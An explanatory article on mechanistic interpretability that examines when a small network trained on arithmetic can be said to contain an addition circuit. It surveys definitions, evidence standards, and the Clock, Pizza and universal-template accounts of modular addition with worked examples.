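# When a small neural network that has learned arithmetic can be said to contain an addition circuit

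## What does it mean to say that a network contains an addition circuit?

An addition circuit is a part of a neural network that, according to the researchers who describe it, does the network's adding. The term comes from mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained network's outputs by examining its internal parts. Small networks that add are convenient to study because anyone can check their answers. Nobody programs a method into these networks. Training adjusts them until their answers are right, and the resulting method can be surprising. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) gives the example of modular addition, which wraps around at a fixed number as hours do on a clock. A small network learned to solve it with waves instead of carrying digits as a person might, and researchers understood how only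 afterwards.

Researchers disagree about what counts as finding an addition circuit in a network. Some use the term for a set of connected parts that computes the sum, while others use it for a few directions in the network's activation space that represent the sum.

### A small network that adds

Suppose a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, receives the symbols 3, +, 4 and =, and has to output 7. Its weights are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every sum. Its activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input, so they differ between 3 + 4 and 3 + 5.

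The transformer begins by turning each symbol into a list of, say, 128 activations. This list is the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and leaving out a rescaling step, one layer computes

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

The first term added comes from attention heads, which copy information from one position in the input to another. The list at "=" contains nothing about the 3 or the 4 until a head copies it there. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that the heads in a layer work independently and that their outputs add up. The other term comes from the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer, which works on each position separately. It multiplies the list by a matrix of weights,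 applies a simple nonlinear function such as setting negative numbers to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. In this layer, the network can combine the two digits into something that stands for 7. A last matrix turns the list at "=" into a score for each possible answer, and the network outputs the answer with the highest score.

A network that does addition can be very small. *Infinity Machine* (2026), which presents an AI agent for research, describes a transformer with one layer, two heads and five parameters. In a contest for adding ten-digit numbers, it got all 10,010 additions right on each of three random seeds. The paper states what each parameter does. For example, one spaces the ten digits evenly around a circle, and another sets the threshold for a carry, the 1 that passes to the next column when a column sums to ten or more. When a network has learned its weights from examples,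 researchers have to work out for themselves what the weights do.

Researchers look for an addition circuit with a handful of tools. A subspace is a set of directions in the space of activations. For example, the ten digits might lie around a circle in one plane of the 128-dimensional space. Projection keeps the part of an activation that lies in a chosen subspace and discards the rest, so projecting onto that plane would keep only the information about which digit it is. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a quantity from activations, such as whether the two digits sum to more than nine. Ablation removes a part of the network or overwrites its output with an uninformative value. For example, researchers replace a head's output with its average over all sums and check whether 3 + 4 still gives 7. Activation patching overwrites the output with its value from another run. Researchers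 copy the head's output from 5 + 4 into the run on 3 + 4 and check whether the answer changes from 7 to 9.

### How the word "circuit" widened

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on an image-recognition network, gave "circuit" its technical sense. It defines a circuit as "a computational subgraph of a neural network", consisting of features and the weighted edges between them. In the essay, a feature is a direction in a layer's activations, often a single neuron. In a drawing of the network with features as points and weights as the lines between them, a circuit is a tightly linked piece. Many of the circuits the essay studies have fewer than a dozen features.

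Under this definition, a circuit in the adding network could consist of a feature for "the first digit is 3", another for "the second digit is 4", and the weights that lead from both to "the sum is 7". Such a circuit need not follow a procedure that anyone can write down. Other parts of the network might do the same job equally well, and the circuit may leave much of the network's behaviour unexplained. Olah and colleagues called their claims speculative and acknowledged that they did not know what many of the smaller weights were for, even in their main example, a family of neurons that detect curves. But their evidence for that example went well beyond what the definition requires. They worked out a curve-detecting procedure from the weights, then set new weights by hand to follow the same procedure, and the handmade version behaved much like the original.

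The word "circuit" spread as research moved to language models. Elhage and colleagues divided each attention head into a "QK circuit", which determines where the head attends, and an "OV circuit", which determines how attending there affects the output. Both are products of weight matrices. Other researchers treated whole heads and MLP layers as the nodes of the graph. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes circuits in this usage as groups of components that closely reproduce the full model's performance on a narrow task. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines a circuit mathematically as a subgraph that researchers hypothesise drives a behaviour. The subgraph defines its own function when everything outside it is held at constant values. Barez and colleagues allow the nodes to be components or features, and a feature may be any geometric structure in activation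 space that predicts and causally affects a concept. For example, a plane with the digits arranged on a circle could be a feature.

Researchers often describe adding networks in terms of frequencies. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) cite a finding by Feucht and colleagues that Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose language model, uses the same 28 neurons in one MLP layer for plain sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. These neurons place numbers on several circles at once, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Queloz and Beckmann call this a general addition circuit, but warn that "the addition circuit" is a singular name for several parallel computations. On the circle of period 5, the number 14 sits at the same point as 4, 9 and 19, so the model needs another circle to tell them apart.

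*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) analyses subspaces of a network's activations instead of its parts, because separately trained networks reach the same behaviour with very different weights. Let $h$ be the activations and $P$ the projection onto a subspace. The subspace is sufficient for a task if replacing $h$ with $Ph$ preserves performance, and necessary if replacing $h$ with $h - Ph$ brings performance close to chance. Schiffman contrasts these "algorithmic cores" with circuitry, but Barez and colleagues recommend checking circuits for sufficiency and necessity too.

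### Five claims of rising strength

A researcher who reports an addition circuit may therefore be asserting any of the following:

1. The sum can be read from the activations.
2. The network uses a particular subspace to produce the sum.
3. A particular subgraph is enough, by itself, to reproduce the network's adding.
4. That subgraph runs a stated algorithm.
5. The algorithm accounts for the network's whole behaviour.

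A successful probe shows only that the sum can be decoded from the network's activations. If the activations at "=" encode the 3 and the 4 separately, a flexible enough probe can add them itself. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that many early probing methods seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, therefore distinguish information that a network represents from information that it uses in its computation. To show that the network uses the information, a researcher has to remove or change it and observe the effect on the output.

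If deleting a plane ruins the sums, the plane matters, but it might hold the sum, only one of the digits, or something that later layers need in order to work at all. Hu and colleagues draw a warning from neuroscience. Briefly silencing a certain brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden loss came from disturbance further downstream. Ablating a head can also hide its importance, because later components sometimes compensate for the loss.

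For the claim that a subgraph $S$ is enough, Barez and colleagues give a score. Let $M$ measure performance, such as the share of sums that come out right, and let $B$ be a set of inputs. Then

$$\mathrm{Sufficiency}(S,B) = \frac{\text{average } M \text{ with everything outside } S \text{ overwritten}}{\text{average } M \text{ of the full network}}.$$

A score near 1 means that the subgraph alone does nearly as well as the network on $B$. A subgraph that passes on sums without carries may still fail on 58 + 67. Several subgraphs may pass, so *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, an online guide to validity in the field, recommends writing "a circuit" rather than "the circuit" and naming the search procedure.

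Showing that a subgraph is sufficient for addition does not show how it computes the answer. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats finding the subgraph and interpreting it as separate phases of research. There are only a hundred ordered pairs of single digits, so a subgraph that had memorised every answer would get the same perfect score as one that added angles on a circle. Telling them apart requires evidence about the intermediate steps. Similarly, "this head belongs to the circuit" and "this is the carry head" need different evidence, because the second claim gives the head a role that an ablation has not tested.

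An algorithm that accounts for all of a network's behaviour has to give the same wrong answers as the network. If a network gets 99 per cent of its additions right, "it adds the numbers" describes only those 99 per cent.

### The strict and the permissive use

Part of the disagreement over "circuit" comes from the word "mechanistic". According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most influence an image classifier. They identify four current uses of the term: work that uncovers causal mechanisms, any work on a model's internals, work by members of a particular research community, and interpretability research in general. Using a probe to read a sum from a network's activations is mechanistic in the second sense, though it doesn't reveal a causal mechanism. Some researchers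 want a definition narrower than all four, under which an explanation must trace a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this would exclude most early work in the field. Even the well-known discovery of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, would explain only one step of that path.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) set four conditions for an explanation. It must be model-level, meaning that it concerns the network itself and not, for example, how a chatbot sends sums to a calculator program. It must be ontic, meaning that it refers to things really present in the network and not to convenient fictions. It must be causal-mechanistic, explaining every step from the digits to the answer, and it must be falsifiable.

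They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate states closely match the network's activations layer by layer. If the network adds angles, a memorised table of sums is behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful. They want explanations detailed enough to be "runnable", meaning close enough to code that someone could formalise and execute them.

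Anyone who accepts these conditions has reason to use "circuit" strictly, mainly because of what people infer from the word. A reader who is told that a network contains an addition circuit will expect it to get sums right that nobody has tested. Queloz and Beckmann argue that a general and reliable procedure justifies such trust, as long as the network keeps using it and it controls the output. A table of memorised answers gives no reason to trust the network on untested sums. *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* describes how easily researchers make this kind of inference. They identify some attention heads, name them after an apparent function, and a few sentences later write that the model computes that function, without any new evidence.

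The permissive use also has good support. It agrees with the 2020 definition and with that of Barez and colleagues, neither of which requires an algorithm. Researchers have to locate the parts before they can interpret them, and a small subgraph that reproduces a network's addition is a real discovery. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) gives a checklist for auditing claims of a minimal circuit, which covers sufficiency, necessity, small size, held-out data, interventions, comparison with null baselines and stability across random seeds. Researchers can meet all of these demanding requirements without explaining how the circuit adds.

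Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves give the permissive side an argument when they say that the right level of precision depends on the purpose. A rough account may be enough for someone who wants to monitor or steer a network, but not for someone who wants guarantees. They add that even the choice of how to measure precision reflects the interpreter's values. This affects their own test, because whether intermediate states "closely match" depends on how closeness is measured. Confusion arises mostly when a researcher has shown that a subgraph suffices and readers assume that the algorithm is known.

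### A strict standard in three parts

To test a proposed circuit by the strict standard, researchers can extract from it a compact program that does the same computation, and put that program in the circuit's place inside the network. They then check whether the altered network behaves like the original, both on ordinary sums and in counterfactual cases, where they change an input or an internal state. If it does, this strongly supports the claim that the circuit runs the stated algorithm on the range of cases tried, although some other program might pass the test too.

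The program has to be compact because the network's own weights already amount to a program that matches the network perfectly but explains nothing. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) treats recovering programs as a separate line of work from recovering circuits. Some researchers restrict a network during training so that it can be converted into code afterwards. Others rewrite a trained transformer as a program and search for a small part of it that suffices.

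Replacement is required because a one-line program for addition gives correct sums whatever happens inside the network. Once installed, the program has to work from what the earlier layers supply and produce a result that the later layers can use. Retraining the network after the replacement can undermine this test. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) replaced attention heads with short symbolic programs in a transformer of about 8,000 parameters that closes quotation marks and brackets. Ordinary retraining then restored the behaviour, but by routing around the program. In later work on a larger model, Somani froze all the other weights so that retraining could not create a new bypass, and stated that the resulting proofs hold for the modified network and not for the original.

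Counterfactual cases test whether a network uses the same intermediate steps as a program, and the theory of causal abstraction formalizes these tests. For example, when adding 23 and 45, no carry passes from the units to the tens. If someone forces the carry to 1 in a program that adds column by column, the answer changes from 68 to 78. The researcher then makes the corresponding change to the network's activations. If the network outputs 78, that is evidence that it has a carry step in the same place as the program. If it still outputs 68, either the network adds differently from the program or the researcher has looked for the carry in the wrong place.

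## What do networks trained on modular addition compute?

Much of the research on addition circuits concerns modular addition, which has no columns and therefore no carries. A network receives two numbers, $a$ and $b$, each between 0 and $p-1$, and has to output the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by $p$. With $p=7$, for example, 3 + 5 makes 8, which wraps around to 1. The numbers are given as arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input indicates that 4 comes after 3. During training, the network has to learn representations of these symbols that make addition possible.

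Researchers usually report that the network arranges the numbers in a circle. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies that found this arrangement and calls it a robust regularity. Researchers agree less about how the network then combines two positions on the circle into a third.

### Adding by rotation

The numbers 0 to $p-1$ can be spaced evenly around a circle. Turning through the angle of $a$ and then the angle of $b$ leads to the position of $a+b$ modulo $p$, because a full turn returns to the starting point. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes how a trained transformer does this with sines and cosines, and calls the procedure Fourier multiplication. For a whole number $k$, the frequency, and $w_k = 2\pi k/p$, the procedure has four steps.

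1. Represent $a$ by the pair $\cos(w_k a), \sin(w_k a)$ and $b$ by the pair $\cos(w_k b), \sin(w_k b)$. At frequency 1 the numbers go round the circle once, and at frequency 2 they go round twice.
2. Combine the two pairs into the cosine and sine of $w_k(a+b)$. If $A = w_k a$ and $B = w_k b$ are the two angles, the angle-addition identities give

$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B,$$
$$\sin(A+B) = \sin A\cos B + \cos A\sin B.$$

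3. Give each candidate answer $c$ the score

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c).$$

4. Do this for several frequencies, add up the scores, and output the candidate with the highest total.

The score in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. Step 3 only multiplies the results of step 2 by fixed numbers, so a weight matrix can do it. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies one input by the other, and a weight matrix can only multiply inputs by constants. Much of the later dispute is about how networks get around this limit.

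Take $p=7$, $a=3$, $b=5$ and frequency 1, so that neighbouring numbers are 51.4 degrees apart. The number 3 sits at 154.3 degrees, with cosine −0.901 and sine 0.434. The number 5 sits at 257.1 degrees, with cosine −0.223 and sine −0.975. Step 2 gives

$$\cos(w_1(a+b)) = (-0.901)(-0.223) - (0.434)(-0.975) \approx 0.62,$$
$$\sin(w_1(a+b)) = (0.434)(-0.223) + (-0.901)(-0.975) \approx 0.78.$$

These are the cosine and sine of 51.4 degrees, which is the position of the number 1. The scores for all seven candidates are:

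| Candidate $c$ | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Sum of 1 and 2 | Sum of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1.12 | −0.50 |

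Frequency 1 alone gives the right answer the highest score, but 0 and 2 are close behind. Frequency 2 places different numbers next to each other on the circle, so it gives 0 and 2 low scores. Adding it increases the right answer's lead over the runner-up from 0.38 to 1.60. With all three frequencies, the lead is 3.50. The extra frequencies matter more when $p$ is large. At $p=113$, frequency 1 alone would separate the right answer from its neighbours by only 0.0015.

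### The evidence from one transformer

Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons on addition modulo $p=113$. They showed it 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the others. It soon got every training pair right but kept failing on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

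To find out what the network had learned, Nanda and colleagues first looked for waves in its weights and activations. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six were noticeable in the embedding, the matrix that turns each number into a list of activations. The later parts of the network used five of these (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which are called its key frequencies. One head's attention repeated at frequency 35, one neuron's activation repeated at frequency 42, and the output scores consisted almost entirely of twenty wave components at the key frequencies. Such regularity is unlikely to arise by chance. It supports the claim that the network represents numbers as positions on circles, but it does not show how the network adds them.

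The second line of evidence comes from the weights that lead from the MLP neurons to the output scores. This matrix has 113 rows, one for each answer, which could point in 113 independent directions. Ten directions nearly suffice, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, and the remainder has less than 0.55 per cent of the matrix's norm. Along each of these directions, $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ or $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ accounts for between 93 and 98 per cent of the variance in the MLP activations. A researcher's probe could show only that the sum can be recovered from the activations. Because the network's own output weights compute the scores from these directions, the finding supports the claim that the network uses this subspace. It also shows steps 3 and 4 of the algorithm directly in the weights.

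Nanda and colleagues then fitted the output scores with the formula $\sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which has only five adjustable coefficients. It explained 95 per cent of the variance in more than 1.4 million scores. When they replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the loss on unseen pairs fell from $2.4\times10^{-7}$ to $4.7\times10^{-8}$. Loss measures how far the network is from giving the right answer a probability of 1, so both values are nearly perfect. The fall is good evidence that the formula captures the part of the output that does the adding, but it also means that the formula adds slightly better than the network does. A full explanation of the network's behaviour would also have to cover the remaining 5 per cent of the variance, which the network computes and the formula leaves out.

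The third line of evidence concerns single neurons. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a degree-two polynomial in the sines and cosines of one key frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. Step 2 needs such terms, for example $\cos(w_k a)\cos(w_k b)$. The neurons also fall into groups by frequency. The 44 neurons of frequency 14, for example, affect the output almost only through waves of that frequency. This evidence comes closest to showing a circuit in the sense of a subgraph, and it supports part of the claim that the subgraph runs a stated algorithm. But a fitted polynomial describes a neuron's output and does not explain how the neuron's weights produce it, and the fit was poor for the other 79 neurons.

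Finally, Nanda and colleagues altered the network's computation and measured the effect on its loss. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably, removing any other frequency did no harm, and removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70 per cent. Inside the network, projecting the MLP activations onto the ten directions halved the loss. Deleting only those ten directions raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability. The ten-dimensional subspace is thus both sufficient and necessary for the network's addition. They also replaced the activations of the 433 well-fitted neurons with the polynomials, which raised the loss by only 3 per cent and left the accuracy unchanged. This last test supports the stronger claim about the algorithm because it replaces the real intermediate values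 with the proposed ones.

A network can contain a mechanism for addition and still add badly, because something else in it interferes. Nanda and colleagues tracked how well the network would perform during training with only the key frequencies, and how well it would perform without them. For the first 1,400 passes, it memorised the training pairs. The Fourier mechanism formed between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while performance on unseen pairs stayed poor. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, then removed the memorised answers, and only after that the accuracy on unseen pairs jumped.

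### The same waves in other networks

Networks other than transformers can also use these waves. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained a recurrent network, which reads its input one symbol at a time and updates an internal state of 256 numbers. The network again learned addition with $p=113$, training on 30 per cent of the pairs. Six frequencies dominated every stage of the network, and the output weights needed twelve directions, two for each frequency. The final state, projected onto these directions, matched waves in $a+b$ with a relative error of less than 2 per cent.

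Rangamani also removed frequencies from the output weights. Removing any single one left accuracy at 99.4 per cent or higher. Removing three lowered it to 87.3 per cent, removing four to 28.3 per cent, and removing all six to 0.885 per cent, the one-in-113 rate expected by chance. Every key frequency mattered in the transformer, but there Nanda and colleagues measured loss, which rises as soon as the right answer's lead shrinks. Accuracy falls only when that lead disappears, so a single frequency can count as necessary by one measure and not by the other.

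Networks without attention or recurrence show most clearly how waves in $a$ and $b$ can become waves in $a+b$. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with a single hidden layer of 512 neurons on addition with $p=23$. Each neuron learned one frequency, and together they covered all eleven possible frequencies. A neuron with frequency $k$ receives the input $\cos(w_k a+\phi)+\cos(w_k b+\phi)$, where the phase $\phi$ shifts both waves. It then adds to the score of each answer $c$ an amount proportional to $\cos(w_k c+2\phi)$, which has twice the input phase.

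The doubling makes sense if the neuron squares its input, the case that He and colleagues use for their theory. Squaring a sum produces a product of its two terms, and

$$2\cos(w_k a+\phi)\cos(w_k b+\phi) = \cos(w_k(a+b)+2\phi) + \cos(w_k(a-b)).$$

The first term on the right contains $a+b$ together with the phase $2\phi$. Multiplying by the output weight $\cos(w_k c+2\phi)$ and averaging over many neurons, with phases spread evenly around the circle, cancels everything whose phases do not match. What remains is

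$$\tfrac12\bigl(1+\cos(w_k(a-b))\bigr)\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

He et al. compare this to a majority vote, in which each neuron gives a noisy signal and the noise cancels across the group. The remaining expression is the score from step 3 multiplied by a factor that depends on $a-b$ rather than on the sum. The factor appears because both inputs have the same phase. If they have independent phases $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, and the output phase is $\phi_1+\phi_2$, the same averaging leaves only $\tfrac12\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$.

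*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves a related result for neurons that set negative inputs to zero, as those in most real networks do. With independent random phases, the probability that the network answers correctly approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. The proof shows that a network can add in this way, but not that training will produce one that does. He and colleagues found that frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and the one that happens to start out strongest and best aligned comes to dominate. This helps explain why networks trained from different random starting points end up with different key frequencies.

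### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that Fourier multiplication is only one of the ways networks solve the task. They renamed this method the Clock and compared two one-layer transformers trained with $p=59$. One had ordinary attention. The other had constant attention, so every head copied equally from all positions, whatever the numbers were. Both networks placed the numbers on circles and got the sums right.

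A network with constant attention cannot use attention to multiply one input by the other. According to Zhong and colleagues, it instead averages the two inputs' positions on the circle, which gives the midpoint between them. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum fall on the same line through the centre of the circle, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is near. The regions around these lines look like slices of a pizza, which gave the algorithm its name.

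The midpoint lies at an angle of $w_k(a+b)/2$, or directly opposite, so the network still has to double the angle. It can do this with absolute values, because $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, never more than about 0.17 away. Absolute values are easy for a layer that sets negative numbers to zero: one neuron handles $x$, another handles $-x$, and their outputs add up to $|x|$. The resulting score is

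$$|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(w_k(a+b-c)),$$

which is the Clock's score multiplied by the distance of the midpoint from the centre.

With $p=7$ and frequency 1, four different pairs of numbers add up to 1 modulo 7. The Clock gives the right answer a score of 1.00 for all of them. The Pizza gives it 1.00 for 4 + 4, 0.90 for 0 + 1, 0.62 for 3 + 5 and 0.22 for 2 + 6. The last score is low because 2 and 6 lie almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is near the centre, where all the slices meet. At frequency 2 the same pair gets 0.90. A network that uses the Pizza therefore needs several circles, so that pairs with low scores on one circle can get high scores on another.

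Zhong and colleagues used three measurements to distinguish the algorithms. The first, gradient symmetricity, compares how an answer's score responds to a small change in the representation of $a$ and to the same change in the representation of $b$. The Pizza algorithm uses only the midpoint of the two representations, so the two responses are the same. In the Clock algorithm, the effect of changing one representation depends on the other. The network with constant attention scored 99.37 per cent on this measure, and the ordinary transformer scored 33.36 per cent.

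Distance irrelevance measures how much the score of the right answer varies among pairs with the same difference $a-b$, as a share of its total variation. It should be low for the Pizza, whose scores depend on that difference. Distance irrelevance was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the ordinary one.

For the third measurement, Zhong and colleagues reduced the embedding to a single circle and compared the output of the constant-attention network with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. The network failed completely at particular values of $a-b$, as the Pizza formula predicts, and its overall accuracy was 32.8 per cent. With three circles its accuracy was 91.4 per cent, while the ordinary transformer needed only three circles to get every answer right.

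The case for the Pizza is stronger than for the Clock. A specific formula fits the network with constant attention and predicts which sums it will get wrong. For the ordinary transformer, the measurements mainly rule out the Pizza. The Clock would produce asymmetric gradients, but so could any other computation that treats the two inputs differently.

Zhong and colleagues also varied the strength of attention gradually between the two designs and found a fairly sharp change from Pizza to Clock, with possible hybrids in between. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy on held-out pairs had embeddings that met the paper's strict test for circles. Among those with two to four layers, the share was 6 to 12 per cent. They left the non-circular networks for later study.

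### One algorithm or several?

The universality hypothesis is that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. If networks with nearly the same design learn different algorithms from the same data, that would count against the hypothesis, and researchers may have to decode each new network from scratch. Two 2025 papers, by overlapping groups of researchers, defend the hypothesis in different ways.

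McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that all these networks follow one template, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem makes it possible to find a number from its remainders. For example, if a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and only 10 is in both sets.

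A prime $p$ has no smaller factors to divide by, so the theorem does not apply directly. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use approximate versions of these sets, made up of numbers that lie close together on the circle of a given frequency. In the table for 3 + 5, the candidates with positive scores are 0, 1 and 2 at frequency 1 and 1, 4 and 5 at frequency 2, so only 1 belongs to both sets.

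The theory is partly true by definition, because a neuron that follows a single wave is positive along one unbroken arc of its circle, and the numbers on that arc form an approximate set of the kind the theory requires. But the paper also makes testable claims. It predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of $p$. By its formula, when $p=113$, four randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 50% chance of separating the right answer from every wrong one by a tenth of the maximum score. When $p$ is around a million, twelve are enough. Networks trained on a wide range of moduli followed the logarithmic curve closely if they had a trainable embedding or more than one hidden layer. Without either, they used all the available frequencies, as the network of He and colleagues did. With a modulus of 66, which has smaller factors, networks favoured frequencies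 that match those factors exactly.

McCracken and colleagues accept that the Clock and the Pizza differ, but compare them to two implementations of the same search procedure, one using a linked list and the other a queue. On this view, Zhong and colleagues described the mechanisms correctly but were too quick to call them separate algorithms, and the disagreement is about the level at which to describe the networks.

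*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) goes further, arguing that the two kinds of transformer do not have distinct circuits and that the Clock, though possible in theory, "does not occur naturally in practice". This is an empirical claim about the inputs to the MLP neurons. If attention had already added the angles, as in the Clock, these inputs would form a circle, with one point for each sum. If attention only adds the two positions, as in the Pizza, they fill a disc.

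Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined the neurons of one frequency in each of the two trained models that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both models, two directions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation, and the points formed a disc. The neurons in both also responded most strongly when $a$ and $b$ were close together, a pattern that had been used to identify the Pizza. A third design, which keeps the two inputs in separate halves of a longer list, needed four directions, and its points formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

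According to a theorem in the paper, the shape is a disc if every neuron gives both inputs the same phase, and a torus if the phases are independent. The same distinction determines whether the factor in $a-b$ appears in a layer of squaring neurons. The disc is also a flattened torus, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues regard both shapes as intermediate steps in a single mapping from pairs of numbers to a circle of answers.

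The result is a serious problem for the claim that attention does the multiplying in an ordinary transformer, since it comes from the model that was meant to show it. But the two kinds of transformer do differ. The paper compares populations of trained networks using a statistical distance that is zero when two populations match. The two kinds of transformer are only 0.03 apart when compared by where each neuron responds most strongly, while both are between 0.17 and 0.20 from the design with separate inputs. The two kinds of transformer are 0.78 apart when compared by gradient symmetricity, which the paper's table labels a very strong difference. The paper also reports that some neurons in ordinary transformers receive a small additional wave in $a+b$, and concludes that attention acts as a weak form of multiplication.

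The 2025 papers conflict less with the original finding than the headlines suggest. Nanda and colleagues placed the multiplication in attention and the MLP layer together, and they found the waves in $a+b$ in the neurons' outputs, whereas the 2025 papers examined the neurons' inputs. As the squaring example shows, a neuron can receive simple waves in $a$ and $b$ and still output a wave in $a+b$. McCracken and colleagues present their work as explaining this previously unexplained result from the 2023 paper. The factual dispute is mostly about Zhong and colleagues' more specific claim that attention finishes adding the angles before the MLP layer begins. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) still describes the Clock and the Pizza as alternative algorithms, then credits McCracken and colleagues with unifying them.

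The remaining question is what counts as the same algorithm. If an algorithm is identified by its intermediate values, the disc and the torus must be treated as different, because the disc loses information. Every pair of numbers opposite each other on the circle has the same midpoint, whatever their sum. The more detailed description also predicts things the general template cannot, such as which sums a network will get wrong with only one circle left. However, only the template predicts how many frequencies a network will use at a new modulus; the Clock and Pizza formulas do not. A claim that a network runs a particular algorithm is therefore incomplete until the researcher specifies which intermediate values the claim includes.

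### The same algorithm in circuits of different sizes

Two networks can use the same algorithm but spread it over very different numbers of neurons. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, use "algorithm" for the procedure and "circuit" for its implementation across neurons. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each on addition with $p=31$, and varied only the learning rule, which determines how the network adjusts its weights.

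In ordinary training, some neurons receive a much stronger learning signal than others. Weight decay shrinks all the weights, and the neurons with weak signals cannot make up for the shrinkage, so they fall out of use. Sager and colleagues rescaled the signals so that every neuron in the first hidden layer received one of equal size, without changing its direction. To measure the effect, they took the strength $a_j$ of each neuron's outgoing weights and calculated an effective number of neurons,

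$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_j a_j\bigr)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2},$$

which is 256 if all neurons have equally strong outgoing weights and 1 if only a single neuron has any. Ordinary training produced a concentrated circuit of about 154 effective neurons, and equal signals produced a distributed one of about 254. Accuracy on unseen pairs was 99.8 per cent in the first case and 97.6 per cent in the second. The change also worked on networks that had already learned to add. Within 300 further passes through the data, a concentrated circuit had spread across nearly the whole layer, while accuracy stayed above 98 per cent.

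The evidence that the algorithm stayed the same is partial. The formula $\sum_k \alpha_k\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, fitted on the training pairs, picked the right answer for every unseen pair in both kinds of network. But when fitted to all the output scores, it explained only 57 per cent of the variance in the concentrated networks and 42 per cent in the distributed ones, compared with 95 per cent in the transformer of Nanda and colleagues. The distributed networks also relied on more frequencies. With only the six strongest kept, they got 69 per cent of unseen pairs right, compared with 86 per cent for the concentrated networks. Sager and colleagues found little sign of a second shared computation in the output that the formula left unexplained, which differed a good deal from one random starting point to another.

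They also checked for the Pizza. Adding its terms to the formula explained almost nothing more, and distance irrelevance was above 0.97 in every network. This fits the geometric account, because these networks receive their two inputs separately and can give them independent phases. The result does not support the claim that transformers use the Clock, because their inputs pass through attention first.

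Networks with larger, distributed circuits kept more of their accuracy when Sager and colleagues deleted neurons at random. Those with smaller, concentrated circuits adapted faster to subtraction, needing 640 passes through the data, compared with 1,540 for networks with distributed circuits and 1,410 for an untrained network. Most of this advantage came from idle neurons, which the networks could use for the new task.

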